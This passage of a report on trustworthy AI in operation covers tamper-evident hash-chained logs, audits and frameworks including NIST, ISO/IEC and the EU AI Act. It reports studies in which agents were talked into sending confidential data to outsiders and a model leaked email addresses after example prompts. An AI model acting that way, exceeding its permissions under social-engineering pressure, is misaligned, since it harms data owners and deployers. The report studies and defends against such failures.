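If somebody changes event 40 from "model returned level 4" to "model returned level 2", h(40) changes, and so does every later code, because each code depends on the one before it. An auditor who recalculates the codes will find that they no longer match the stored ones.

A person who controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating all the codes after event 40, which takes a computer seconds. Somebody else therefore has to hold the latest code. The hospital could send it to an outside auditor every hour without revealing any patient data. A rewritten chain would end in a different code from the auditor's copy, and the comparison would also reveal any entries cut off the end. An edit would escape detection only if somebody made it before the next hourly code went out.

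A matching hash chain proves that nobody has altered the log since the auditor received the code, but not that the log is accurate or complete. If a thermometer reads low, the chain preserves the wrong temperature, and if a nurse uses a colleague's login, it preserves the wrong name. An event that the logger never recorded leaves no gap in the chain. ISO/IEC describes integrity checking as ensuring that log data are accurate, complete and free from tampering, but a hash chain addresses only tampering.

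To check that the log is complete, the hospital needs a count from another source. If it registered 500 patients on Tuesday and the log contains 497 triage levels, three are missing. The overall share of missing entries can be misleading, though, because a logger is most likely to lose entries when the system is overloaded. For example, if the model ranks 9,000 patients in a month on ordinary shifts with a 1% error rate, and 1,000 on very busy shifts with a 5% error rate, it makes 90 errors on ordinary shifts and 50 on busy ones. If the logger loses every entry from the busy shifts, the log is 90% complete but lacks 36% of the errors.

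Hash chains also complicate deletion. When old entries reach the end of their retention period, the hospital can delete them and keep their last code as the starting point for the rest. Deleting one patient's entry from the middle is harder, because the auditor needs its text to recalculate the next code. The hospital can avoid this problem by storing the clinical details separately and putting only a code for them in the chain. It should calculate that code from the details and a random number, and delete the number along with the details. Otherwise somebody could work out the deleted details by trying every likely combination of age, pulse and temperature.

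### Operational audits

Vadlamani and colleagues describe an operational audit as one that examines the wider system around a model, including data collection, logging and service uptime. Such an audit can find failures that come from how the parts fit together, such as the queue software receiving a different level from the one the model sent.

An auditor of the triage model could check for missing log entries by picking 50 patients from the admissions register and looking for their entries, and for false ones by picking 50 entries and looking for the patients. If all 50 patients have entries, the 3/n bound still allows for up to about 6% of entries to be missing. A hospital that promises 99% complete records would therefore need a sample of about 300 patients with no missing entries.

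Vadlamani and colleagues leave how people respond to a model's outputs to a separate type of audit. A hospital with a perfect log could therefore pass an operational audit even if the log showed that nurses had approved every wrong level.

Access to the evidence also varies. Internal teams usually see everything. Independent auditors typically get controlled access to documents and tests, and regulators may review logs. Outside researchers and users can generally test only inputs and outputs. Patients' families have at best about the same access as users, so they depend on an auditor or regulator to check the log for them.

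### Can periodic audits keep up with agents?

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* that periodic, document-based audits can't keep pace with AI agents, which act quickly, behave differently from one run to the next, and may exist only for the length of a task. Auditors are too few and have too little time, and organisations hold too little evidence in a usable form. The paper compares this with cybersecurity, where companies moved from periodic checklists to continuous monitoring of their safeguards.

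Auditors can estimate a fast agent's failure rate by checking a random sample of its actions. An agent that takes five actions a second takes about 158 million a year, more than any auditor could read, but the accuracy of a random sample barely depends on the size of the total. If an auditor checks 1,000 randomly chosen actions and finds no failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, whether the agent took a million actions or a billion.

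Change is a better reason to doubt periodic audits. If a company updates its agent every two weeks, an annual audit that tests the current version covers one of about 26 versions. A fault that starts at a random time between annual audits will continue for six months on average before the next audit. If an agent existed for only ten minutes in March, an auditor in December can examine it only through its log.

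Lupo and colleagues propose breaking each general claim, such as "people can override this system", into specific controls with automatic tests. Each test passes or fails, and software combines the results into a status for the claim, the system and the organisation. For the triage model, a program could change a fictitious patient's level every hour and check that the patient moves up the queue. This test would find a broken override within an hour but would not show whether nurses notice real errors.

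Combining many such tests can produce many false alarms. If a system undergoes 200 tests a day, each with an independent 1% chance of failing by mistake, and any single failure fails the whole system, it will fail wrongly on about 87% of days. Averaging the results would avoid this but could hide one serious failure among 199 passes.

The paper compares 13 existing frameworks for auditing AI and finds that they rely mainly on documents and lack the automation that agents require. Its own framework reaches the "posture-ready" level on the same benchmark, but this is weak evidence of an advantage because the researchers designed both the framework and the benchmark. They also mapped Australian government guardrails to a deployment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. This shows how the method works in practice, but not that it catches more failures than a periodic audit.

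A company could also combine continuous logging with periodic audits. An auditor who samples a whole year's log can cover all 26 versions, although the findings still arrive late. The company can then concentrate its automatic tests on the few controls whose failure would do serious harm within days.

### The costs of continuous logging

ISO/IEC acknowledges that logging adds complexity and cost and can slow a system down. Storage costs depend on the system. At 2 kilobytes per decision, the triage model's 500 daily decisions fill about 1 megabyte a day, which costs almost nothing to keep. An agent that takes five actions a second, with 20 kilobytes of commands and replies for each, produces about 8.6 gigabytes a day. A company that runs 1,000 such agents around the clock and keeps the logs for six months would need about 1,600 terabytes. It could store less by keeping full details only for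 risky actions, such as payments and deletions. The international draft also allows logging to vary with risk, and allows more frequent entries during a cyberattack.

Privacy is a harder problem, because the most useful fields are often the most sensitive. The sample record contains a patient's condition and shows how quickly a named nurse worked and how often she disagreed with the model. If managers used the log to rank staff, nurses might avoid overrides they would have to justify later. The hospital could replace names with codes that only an investigator can look up, but an auditor must still be able to find out who acted.

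Collecting logs also achieves little if nobody uses them. Lupo and colleagues report that organisations rarely link logs systematically to their claims about governance. This finding concerns how organisations use logs and does not measure how many events the logs miss. Reading all 500 of the triage model's daily entries at one minute each would take more than eight hours, so a hospital would have to rely on automatic alerts and read a sample.

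An unread log can still help investigators after an accident, when they know which patient to look for, but only if it contains what they need. A missing field may go unnoticed for years. To find such gaps early, the hospital could pick a past override at random every few months and ask someone from another department to reconstruct it from the records alone.

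## How the main frameworks treat trustworthiness in operation

A hospital can consult several published frameworks on what to log, how often to check its triage model for drift, and who may overrule the model. The frameworks differ on what trustworthiness consists of, how reliability fits into it, whether to judge it at release or throughout use, who checks it, and whether compliance is mandatory.

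### The ISO/IEC standards

ISO/IEC defines trustworthiness as meeting stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, without fixing a list of properties. Both its general vocabulary and its AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, treat reliability as one characteristic among many. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020) surveys threats to AI systems, ways to build trust such as transparency and controllability, and ways to assess properties such as reliability, resilience and privacy. It excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope, so a hospital could use it as a checklist of topics but not to decide whether logs that are 97% complete are good enough.

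The requirements in ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) apply to an organisation rather than to an AI system. It is a management standard, like the quality standard ISO 9001. An organisation has to set objectives for its work with AI, assess the risks and the effects on people, monitor the results, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists controls, including event logs and the monitoring of systems in operation, and the organisation must justify in writing any control it leaves out. An outside body can audit these arrangements and issue a certificate.

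If the maker of the triage model holds such a certificate, the hospital knows that the maker has a procedure for handling error reports, but not how many errors the model makes.

### The NIST framework and its revision

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. A system is valid if objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements of a particular use. For reliability, NIST adopts the fuller ISO/IEC definition, which specifies a time period and conditions.

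NIST treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and draws it as the base for the other characteristics. A triage model that ranks patients badly is therefore not trustworthy, even if the hospital records its mistakes carefully. The image of a base is slightly misleading, though, because some of the other characteristics don't depend on reliability. NIST mentions systems that are inaccurate but secure, transparent and protective of privacy, and calls them undesirable.

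NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions. Organisations assign responsibilities under Govern, identify the context and risks under Map, assess the risks under Measure, and decide how to respond under Manage. *Measure*, NIST's guide to the third function, suggests that organisations compare performance before and after deployment, set acceptable limits, plan corrections for when a system exceeds them, and keep checking whether their metrics are suitable. Assessments should involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not develop the system, and organisations should consult affected communities where necessary.

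NIST asks organisations to document any characteristic they can't measure and explain why. The hospital could do this for how attentive its nurses are to the triage model, because the override rate is an ambiguous measure of attention. Documenting this limitation would be more informative than reporting the rate alone.

The Manage function of NIST's framework covers most of the correction side of operational trustworthiness. Under it, organisations decide who can override or deactivate a system whose results don't fit its intended use, and they plan for monitoring, appeals, incidents, recovery and changes after deployment. But it sets no deadlines or error rates, and each organisation decides how much risk to accept. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's main page, describes the whole framework as intended for voluntary use.

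NIST is now revising its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST says the White House directed it, in a July 2025 plan, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instructions don't mention reliability, monitoring or records. In a June 2026 security announcement, NIST (2026) presented a mathematical proof, based on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal systems, as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

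On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) asked for public comments on a draft of version 2.0, the "SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework". The draft keeps the four functions. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that a September executive order told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", so the new name probably doesn't mean that the framework now covers only systems more capable than people.

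### From principles to the AI Act

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted principles for trustworthy AI in 2019 and updated them in 2024. The five principles concern inclusive growth and well-being; human rights, fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Reliability falls under the fourth, which states that systems should function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions. The 2024 update added that there should be ways to override, repair or safely retire a system that behaves badly. The principles are a recommendation to governments and are not legally binding.

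The European Commission's expert group published its ethics guidelines in the same year. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life cycle. They set seven requirements, which are human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Reliability is part of technical robustness and safety. The group later published a voluntary self-assessment list for organisations.

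The AI Act turned much of this into law. According to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, the aim is to foster trustworthy AI in Europe, but the Act doesn't define "trustworthy". It imposes separate duties on high-risk systems, such as those for data, logging, transparency and human oversight. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life cycle, which is the closest the Act comes to a duty of reliability. Environmental well-being, one of the seven requirements of 2019, appears mainly in provisions for voluntary codes of conduct.

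The EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply to systems such as recruitment software and certain safety components. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems for triaging emergency patients. The duties don't apply to most AI systems, which the European Commission says pose little or no risk.

The European standards series prEN 18229, called the *AI trustworthiness framework*, is meant to make several of these duties precise enough to test. Its drafts on logging and human oversight add detail to Articles 12 and 14. The series treats each duty separately, without an overall judgement of trustworthiness.

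### The legal position in December 2026

Providers and deployers do not yet have to meet the EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the dates set by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
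| AI embedded in regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A triage model that also counts as a medical device could fall under both headings, which makes the date its duties begin less certain. Until then, the hospital can require logging and monitoring in its purchase contract, and existing medical device rules may also apply.

Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The European Commission originally wanted them by April 2025 and then extended the deadline to August 2025, but the standards bodies missed both dates. The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers. Providers therefore do not yet have a finished European standard on how accurate their systems should be or what to log.

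As adopted in 2024, Article 111 generally exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. The exemption gives providers a reason to avoid large design changes, even ones that would make a system safer.

### A list of properties for defence

The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), which the European Defence Agency hosts, adapts general vocabulary to defence. Its annex defines more than 30 properties and suggests how to measure each, where a method exists. Many of the definitions come from ISO/IEC 22989, including those of controllability, reliability and robustness. Others reflect military concerns, such as protecting a system from reverse engineering.

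The annex's suggested measurements don't always match its definitions. It defines reliability as consistent intended behaviour, but measures it partly by how well a system handles unfamiliar data and deliberate attacks, which ISO/IEC would call robustness. It assigns failure rates, the classical measure of reliability, to a separate property called dependability. An army that asked two suppliers for "reliability" figures could get attack-test results from one and a failure rate from the other.

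The TAID Working Group measures resilience by the mean time to recovery (MTTR). Availability combines this with the mean time to failure (MTTF):

Availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

Availability alone doesn't show which tasks a system is suited to. A system that runs for an average of 1,000 hours between failures and takes one hour to recover has an availability of 99.9%, as does one that fails every 100 hours and recovers in six minutes. The first is better for a task that must run for ten hours without interruption, and the second is better for a task that can't tolerate an hour-long gap.

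Several properties have no metric, including observability, which is how well people can infer a system's internal state from its outputs. For controllability, the annex only refers readers to ISO/IEC documents. Correcting a running system depends on both properties.

### Assessing the deployed system

Research frameworks published in 2026 assess a language model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and human oversight, because testing the model alone can't show whether a company gave it the password to a live database.

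Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, define the trustworthiness of an agent by five measurable properties.

| Property | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Complete legitimate tasks correctly, without refusing them needlessly |
| Robustness | Keep to its task despite hostile instructions or faulty data |
| Safety | Stay within its permissions and get confirmation for risky actions |
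| Social and ethical alignment | Treat people fairly, resist manipulation and protect private information |
| Operational integrity | Work within its limits, recover from faults and leave a record that others can audit |

The researchers want to average each property over the situations that an agent will meet in use, in their actual proportions. This is the operational profile that Littlewood and Strigini required for software in 1993. The new framework also allows more weight for dangerous situations:

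T(a) = Σ w(s) m(a, s) / Σ w(s)

Here m(a, s) is the set of five scores for agent a in situation s, and w(s) is the situation's weight. Suppose 99% of an agent's tasks are routine and it breaks no rules in them. In the other 1%, somebody invents an excuse to get confidential data, and the agent refuses only 23% of the time. Its average safety score is still 99.2%. If each of these requests counts 50 times as much as a routine task, the score falls to 74%.

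To test the framework, the researchers ran 13 models as agents on 100 invented tasks with simulated tools. Reliability scores ranged from 0.89 to 1, and safety scores from 0.09 to 0.68. The median safety score was 0.23 based on the published results for each model, though the paper's text gives 0.18. In one safety task, a user claimed that the legal department wanted a document sent to an outside auditor.

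The gap between these scores is direct evidence that agents can complete ordinary tasks well and still exceed their authority. The size of the gap is less informative, because the researchers deliberately made the safety tasks deceptive while the reliability tasks were mostly benign. The study used only 26 reliability tasks, so by the usual calculation even a perfect score is consistent with a failure rate as high as about 11%. None of the models came from Anthropic or Google.

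Qi and colleagues then added two safeguards. One marked all tool output as untrusted data, and the other blocked risky actions that nobody had confirmed. They had designed both after studying the failures of a single small model, but all 13 agents improved. For the larger of two OpenAI models, the severity-weighted failure rate fell from 48% to zero. For Qwen3-32B it fell only from 46% to 44%, because its users mostly asked directly for the forbidden action. The same model can therefore be much safer in one deployment than in another, although such safeguards don't help every model equally.

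The scoring is less suited to assessing the deployed system. In the first trial, an attempted forbidden action counted as a violation even if the safeguard blocked it. This is useful for judging the model, but a customer whose confidential file was kept from leaking would probably count the block as a success. The scores also provide little information about records. Operational integrity by definition includes an auditable trail, but the researchers' nine types of failure did not include a missing or incomplete trail.

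*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) starts from resilience instead. It judges an agent's trustworthiness by its ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to disturbances while staying within acceptable limits. For an agent that helps run a power grid, this could mean noticing that a storm will take it outside its tested conditions, keeping the voltage within limits when a sensor fails, restoring normal service, and changing its plans for the next storm.

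In ISO/IEC's governance definition, resilience covers almost the same four ideas, but it is only one characteristic of trustworthiness. An agent could handle every disruption well and still leak customers' data. Al-Refai and colleagues avoid this problem by adding five dimensions: safety, robustness and reliability, transparency, accountability, and privacy and security. They also follow an agent's work through ten stages, from perception to audit, to find where safeguards are missing.

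Adaptation is the hardest of the four abilities to reconcile with verification. An agent that changes its methods after each storm gradually becomes a different system from the one engineers tested. The survey calls for versioned policies and records of what the agent has added to its memory. These let people reconstruct a change but don't show that it was safe.

For robots and other machines, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six levels.

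| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0 | No claim of trustworthiness |
| T1 | Predefined behaviour within strict physical limits, under constant supervision |
| T2 | Selected skills, with monitoring and a person ready to take over |
| T3 | A complete task under tested conditions, including recovery from specified problems |
| T4 | Several tasks, with foreseeable failures handled without immediate human help |
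| T5 | A claim that people keep valid as tasks, models and conditions change |

A level applies to a particular robot doing particular work in a particular place. A delivery robot could be at T3 in a hospital's corridors and at T0 in its car park. The assessment covers capability, safety, system safeguards, evidence and governance. The level can't exceed what the weakest safety-critical area supports, and it can fall when evidence expires, monitoring stops or an incident remains unresolved.

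The scale mixes the strength of the evidence with how much a robot does by itself. A guarded machine that has repeated one movement safely for 20 years fits the description of T1, although the evidence for it may be much stronger than for a new warehouse robot at T3. The survey allows that a narrow industrial system could reach T4, which is hard to reconcile with its definition of T4 as covering several tasks or combinations of skills. It also leaves numerical thresholds to future standards for each field, so two assessors could currently give the same robot different levels.

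### Where the frameworks disagree

| Framework | What trustworthiness consists of | Place of reliability | When to judge it | Who checks | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC vocabularies and TR 24028 | Meeting stakeholders' expectations verifiably | One characteristic among many | Open | Open | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Sets rules for managing AI instead | A possible objective | Continuously, with periodic audits | The organisation, and a certifier if it wants a certificate | Only through contracts or other rules |
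| NIST | Seven characteristics | The base, together with validity | Before release and in use | The organisation, preferably with independent assessors | No |
| OECD principles | Five principles | Within robustness, security and safety | Throughout the life cycle | Open | No |
| EU guidelines of 2019 | Lawful, ethical and robust AI, with seven requirements | Within technical robustness and safety | Throughout the life cycle | The organisation | No |
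| EU AI Act | An aim, pursued through separate duties | Within consistent performance | At release, after substantial modifications and through monitoring | The provider or an independent body, then authorities | Yes, with most high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| TAID Working Group | More than 30 properties | One property, separate from dependability | Open | Open | No |
| Qi and colleagues | Five properties of a deployed agent | One of the five | In repeated tests until the agent is ready | Whoever runs the tests | No |
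| Al-Refai and colleagues | Resilience, with five dimensions | Shares a dimension with robustness | Throughout the agent's work | Open | No |
| *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* | Sustained success at acceptable risk | Part of the definition | Continuously, and the level can fall | Left to standards for each field | No |

Some of these differences are only in wording. The 2019 guidelines call a system reliable if it works properly across a range of inputs and situations, which is close to what ISO/IEC calls robustness. NIST puts reliability at the base and the guidelines treat it as part of robustness, but an engineer following either would test the triage model on both ordinary and unusual patients. The hospital can avoid most of the confusion by asking for the test conditions and results instead of asking whether the model is "reliable".

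The frameworks also differ on whether a strength can make up for a weakness, which would change the verdict on a system. In the earlier example, an update raised the triage model's accuracy but reduced complete logging from 99% to 80%. An organisation following NIST could accept this trade-off if it judged the risk tolerable and documented why. The AI Act's duties apply separately, so better accuracy would not excuse a breach of the logging duty. The levels for robots also rule out such trade-offs in safety-critical areas.

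The frameworks also differ on whether to include fairness. NIST, the OECD, Qi and colleagues, and the 2019 guidelines all include it. ISO/IEC's definition includes it only if stakeholders expect it, and the five areas for assessing robots don't list it. A robot that understood some accents much worse than others could reach a high level on that scale if its average performance was good and the failures caused no physical danger.

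Nearly all the main frameworks support checking a system after release, but they differ in what has to happen when the system changes. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, and the scale for robots allows a changed robot to be given a lower level. NIST recommends tracking changes and correcting problems, but it imposes no consequences on companies that ignore this advice.

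### Low expectations, trade-offs and paperwork

A system can satisfy the ISO/IEC definition, which requires meeting stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, simply because those expectations are low. The maker of the triage model could promise only that the model will put 60% of patients with sepsis in the two most urgent levels, and then prove that it does. The expectations of patients and nurses matter too, but the definition gives no method for finding out what patients expect or for settling a disagreement between them and the hospital.

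NIST's refusal to set a general limit is easier to defend, because acceptable error rates vary widely between uses. The AI Act takes a middle course. It requires "appropriate" accuracy, and the provider must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use, so buyers would at least see a low figure. Until the relevant standards are finished, though, providers and regulators have little guidance on what is appropriate for a given use.

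Lists of characteristics also rarely explain what to do when two characteristics conflict. For example, keeping detailed logs for ten years helps families investigate a death but exposes more patients to a data leak. The expert group of 2019 said that organisations should identify such conflicts, give reasons for their choices and document them. If no ethically acceptable compromise exists, they should not use the system in that form. Following this advice makes somebody answerable for the choice, but it does not determine which choice is right.

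Qi and colleagues offer a more exact procedure, which compares two agents property by property and checks whether one is at least as good on all five. If neither is, the deployer assigns weights to the properties. For example, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Large-2 had equal scores for reliability and operational integrity. Llama scored higher on robustness (1.00 against 0.80) and social alignment (0.61 against 0.39), and Mistral scored higher on safety (0.64 against 0.55). If robustness and social alignment have equal weights, Mistral has the higher weighted score only if the weight on safety is more than about 4.6 times the weight on each of them.

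A hospital could discuss that figure more easily than a general call for balance. But the deployer still chooses the weights, and the data may not justify such precision. Mistral's lead on safety comes from two tasks out of 22, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The most practical objection is that following a process doesn't show that a system behaves well. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* counts at least 74 published classifications of AI risk and finds that almost all only name the risks. It similarly criticizes the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 for leaving assessors to turn words such as "accuracy" into measurements with little help. The company behind the taxonomy performs audits and keeps most of its own thresholds private, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

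Its worked example shows what a list leaves out by grading the risk that a model reveals personal data, in this case email addresses. In published tests of a GPT-4 version from March 2023, the model revealed them in none of the trials with a plain request, 51% after one example of a disclosure, and 84% after three. The auditors convert each rate to a severity from 0 to 5 and base the grade on the worst result, which gives an E, the lowest grade. An average of 45% would have hidden how easily the model's protection failed. The grade still depends on chosen thresholds, and for this type of leak the highest severity begins only at 60%. Under the taxonomy, even one leak in a regulated setting may deserve a worse rating than the leak rate alone would give.

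Supporters of management standards can reply that a behavioural test covers only one version of a system on one date, while a good process can catch a fault introduced by the next update. The two kinds of evidence measure different things, and a process certificate is a poor substitute for test results. A hospital could get some evidence of both kinds by asking a certified maker for the last ten serious error reports the maker has received, the time taken to correct each error, and the test that confirmed each correction.
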